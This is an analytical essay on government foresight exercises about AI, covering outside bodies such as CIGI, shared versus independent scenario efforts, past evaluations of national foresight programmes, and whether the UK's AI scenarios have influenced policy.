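### Outside bodies and the need for a client

An outside body doesn't need a minister's approval to examine a future that officials find embarrassing or far-fetched. For example, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) wrote scenarios about superintelligence for its workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office. International bodies can also produce work that governments would find hard to dismiss as a rival's propaganda because scientists from competing countries worked on it, as with the Singapore Consensus.

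Outside bodies also have their own aims. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote their report for a CIGI initiative set up to advance international governance of AI's global risks, and cooperation is the report's main response to all three scenarios that include superintelligence. That may be the right response, but officials should ask someone with different aims to examine it.

Many outside exercises also lack anyone in government who has promised to use the results. *The role of foresight in shaping the next production revolution* (Havas and Weber, 2017) calls a committed policy client a fundamental condition for foresight to have an effect. The Privy Council Office could be that client in the Canadian case, but no government has to respond to the Singapore Consensus.

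A client committed to foresight may also interfere with it. Havas and Weber think that foresight must be close enough to decisions to affect them but independent enough to produce original ideas. They think the right balance depends on the circumstances. Havas and colleagues similarly want political support to be both "strong" and "distant". A minister could come close to this by promising to respond publicly to the findings by a fixed date, while having no say in them.

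### One shared baseline or many independent efforts?

Porter's case for independent efforts starts with the United States, where central planning of research is unpopular. American agencies, academies and companies study the future separately, and nobody combines their conclusions into a national plan. Porter argues that this arrangement becomes more attractive as innovation becomes faster and less predictable, because a breakthrough can overturn a central plan's expectations about where progress will come from. If many groups each watch their own field, one of them is more likely to notice the breakthrough and be free to use it. He therefore thinks radical innovation calls for less foresight than gradual improvement does.

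Porter offers this as a judgement and doesn't compare countries' results. A simple calculation shows why it is attractive. Suppose one team has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an important change in the month it happens. With five independent teams, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If five teams each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of months, the government will hear at least one in about 23 per cent of months, and someone has to work out which alarms to believe. The teams must also be independent, because five teams that all rely on METR's measurements could easily miss the same change.

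The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its AI scenarios as a "shared baseline", so that their long-term plans are consistent. Suppose the Treasury expects AI to displace few workers by 2030, while the department that pays unemployment benefits expects it to displace many. The Treasury would then set aside too little for the benefits the other department plans to pay. With shared scenarios, a minister could ask both what they would do in the Transformation Economy scenario and check whether their answers fit together, even if their forecasts still differed.

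Monteiro and Dal Borgo treat the American arrangement as a weakness. They cite authors who argue that the United States has plenty of technical experts, and agencies that do foresight independently, but no central office to create demand for it and connect it to policy. They also cite an OECD study that found "pockets of excellence" in Ireland, such as horizon scanning in the agriculture department, but weak links between this work and strategic planning.

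Canada has both central and separate foresight efforts. The federal foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, published four AI scenarios in February 2026, 11 months after the Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop on CIGI's five scenarios. Officials can use each set to find what the other omits, but an official who favours a policy could also choose whichever set makes it look better.

Porter objects to central plans that set research priorities. A shared baseline of scenarios doesn't decide what to fund, so it conflicts with his argument less than it may seem to. The danger is that every department inherits the same gaps. The British set, for example, has no scenario in which AI advances quickly but adoption stays narrow.

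The Government Office for Science encourages departments to develop more specific scenarios from its set. This would help fill the gaps if departments were free to contradict the baseline as well as add detail to it. Some officials already write their own. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the leader of a Cabinet Office foresight team suggests three scenarios for how AI might affect government analysts over five years.

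### What evaluations have found

There is very little good evidence of which foresight exercises have changed decisions, which makes it harder to choose between these bodies. In 2010 Havas and colleagues could draw on only four evaluations of foresight programmes, in Britain, Sweden, Malta and Hungary. A fifth, of a German programme, was not public.

They divide the possible effects by function and by how long each takes to appear. Foresight can inform policymakers, advise them on strategy, or make policies easier to carry out, which they call facilitating. The table gives one example for each combination.

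| Function | Immediate effect | Intermediate effect | Ultimate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | People understand other groups' views better | The shared understanding lasts | New people help to shape the field |
| Advising | Hidden agendas come into the open | Participants identify options for action | Government adopts new policies |
| Facilitating | Participants express a common vision | They form networks and start projects | Policies fit together better |

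Of foresight's effects, governments probably care most about new policies, but these take time to appear. The evaluation of Britain's second programme came out while the programme was still running. The Maltese and Swedish evaluations came one year after the exercises ended, and the Hungarian one came after three years.

The evaluations also mix effects that an outsider could check with the opinions of people who took part. Here the two are apart.

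| Programme | Effects an outsider could check | Effects that people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 2002 | New areas of work in existing research programmes; continued high funding for flood management | The Treasury said the flood study had contributed; people from industry found events interesting |
| Sweden, 2002–04 | Forums where young people debated the future | Nearly everyone enjoyed taking part; participants' networks grew |
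| Malta, 2002–04 | An updated research and innovation strategy, and a programme to carry it out | More awareness of research policy among local people |
| Hungary, 1997–2001 | Passages from the programme's reports in government documents | Longer-term and more interdisciplinary thinking |

Survey answers and documents give different evidence about the influence of Hungary's foresight programme. The 62 respondents to the evaluators' survey thought the programme had changed attitudes but had little influence on the direction of research. Yet the programme's ideas, and sometimes its exact wording, appeared in documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology. The government's first strategy for science, technology and innovation, approved in March 2007, six years after the programme ended, refers explicitly to the programme's visions of the future. An evaluation after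 one year would have missed this.

Text copied from foresight reports shows that somebody read them, so it is better evidence of influence than a participant's impression. But officials can also copy a passage to support a decision they have already made.

Malta's organisers made one pilot project easier to evaluate by naming their measures of success in advance, including changes to the text of the National Development Plan. The assessment concluded that they had met their objectives.

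In Sweden, the organisers finished their main report too late to influence a research bill. Some readers thought the report was party-political, and its recommendations went beyond what any single ministry could carry out.

Even when a policy changes, foresight may not be the cause. The people who lead foresight exercises often also advise ministries, so their ideas might have reached ministers anyway. The US Office of Science and Technology thought that some or all of the British programme's successes might have happened without it, in part or later. Havas and colleagues reply that people are more likely to act on a vision they developed together than on one adviser's idea. This is plausible, but they describe no comparison between a ministry that took part in an exercise and a similar one that did not.

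Foresight can affect policy sooner when it is part of writing the policy. Havas and colleagues cite the Austrian transport ministry's review of its technology strategy as an example. The effect of the foresight is no easier to identify, though, because the foresight becomes hard to separate from the rest of the ministry's work.

### Why findings go unused

Monteiro and Dal Borgo use the term "impact gap" for the distance between what foresight produces and what governments do with it. They draw on earlier OECD work, which concluded that governments' failure to use foresight is a bigger problem than a shortage of useful foresight. Ministers may think only about the short term, departments may not share what they know, and reports may arrive late or be hard to use. Weak evaluation adds to the problem because a foresight office cannot easily learn which of its products helped.

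Much of Monteiro and Dal Borgo's evidence comes from conversations with foresight units about their own work. Spain's national foresight office, for example, sent its report *Spain 2050* to more than 300 senior officials. The country's legislative agenda later included similar approaches, and the office attributes this to having written the report with experts and ministers' offices. An outsider could check that the report was sent, but the explanation is the office's opinion of its own influence. The report may also have described what the government already wanted to do. Monteiro and Dal Borgo present their paper as a set of hypotheses to test.

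Priebe, Veit and Warnke, in *Understanding Foresight‐Policy Interactions*, look for the causes in how ministries work. Their study, funded by the German Federal Chancellery, draws on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 31 federal civil servants, most of whom had commissioned foresight studies or worked in a foresight group. They explain that one ministry usually drafts a policy and the others check it later for conflicts with their own interests. The resulting compromise may not reflect the evidence, and nobody is responsible for finding connections between different ministries' proposals. Better foresight methods would not solve this problem, which is particularly awkward for AI because many ministries have an interest in it.

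Politicians may also ask for advice to get expert support for a decision they have already made, or to gain time while appearing active. In a 2021 assessment of a South Korean government exercise, quoted by Priebe and colleagues, Heo and Seo found that foresight sometimes becomes "a means of deferring urgent and politically arguable decisions and actions".

Using foresight to delay a decision can do more harm than running a symbolic exercise. For instance, a government could commission an 18-month study of AI agents and cite it whenever someone called for a rule. The government would look careful, and the study might be good, but companies would have released several new generations of agents before anyone decided anything. Publishing a decision date before the study begins would make this tactic harder.

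Heo and Seo's assessment covers one country, and they say only that this happens sometimes. Priebe and colleagues also describe a more encouraging study from Singapore, where individuals who championed foresight helped make it part of the civil service's routine. That study examines how officials adopted foresight, not whether their decisions improved.

### Have the British AI scenarios changed a policy?

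The Government Office for Science says departments have used its AI scenarios widely, but, like the Spanish office, it is describing its own work. Wide use also would not show that the scenarios changed decisions, because a department can run a useful workshop without changing anything afterwards.

The health department clearly used the scenarios, adapting them, but a brief search of government pages and news reports found no policy that any department had changed because of them.

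They may still have had influence. A department might abandon a bad idea after a workshop and never mention it in public. The latest set came out only in June 2026, and its influence could take years to become visible, as the Hungarian programme's did.

A policy can resemble the scenarios without having been influenced by them. The June 2026 set, for example, has job losses as a separate uncertainty. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The scenarios may have contributed, but the Treasury presents the money as a response to workers' concerns about AI replacing them, which many other people had raised. Showing influence would require evidence of what the Treasury was planning before its officials saw the scenarios and what they changed afterwards.

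For now, the evidence that the AI scenarios influenced decisions is weaker than the evidence for the flood study, which includes a named strategy, a spending decision and a Treasury statement. The Government Office for Science could collect better evidence cheaply by asking each department to write down its plan before a workshop and report a year later what it had changed and why. Departments could keep sensitive answers private, as long as someone outside the office checked them and published the totals.
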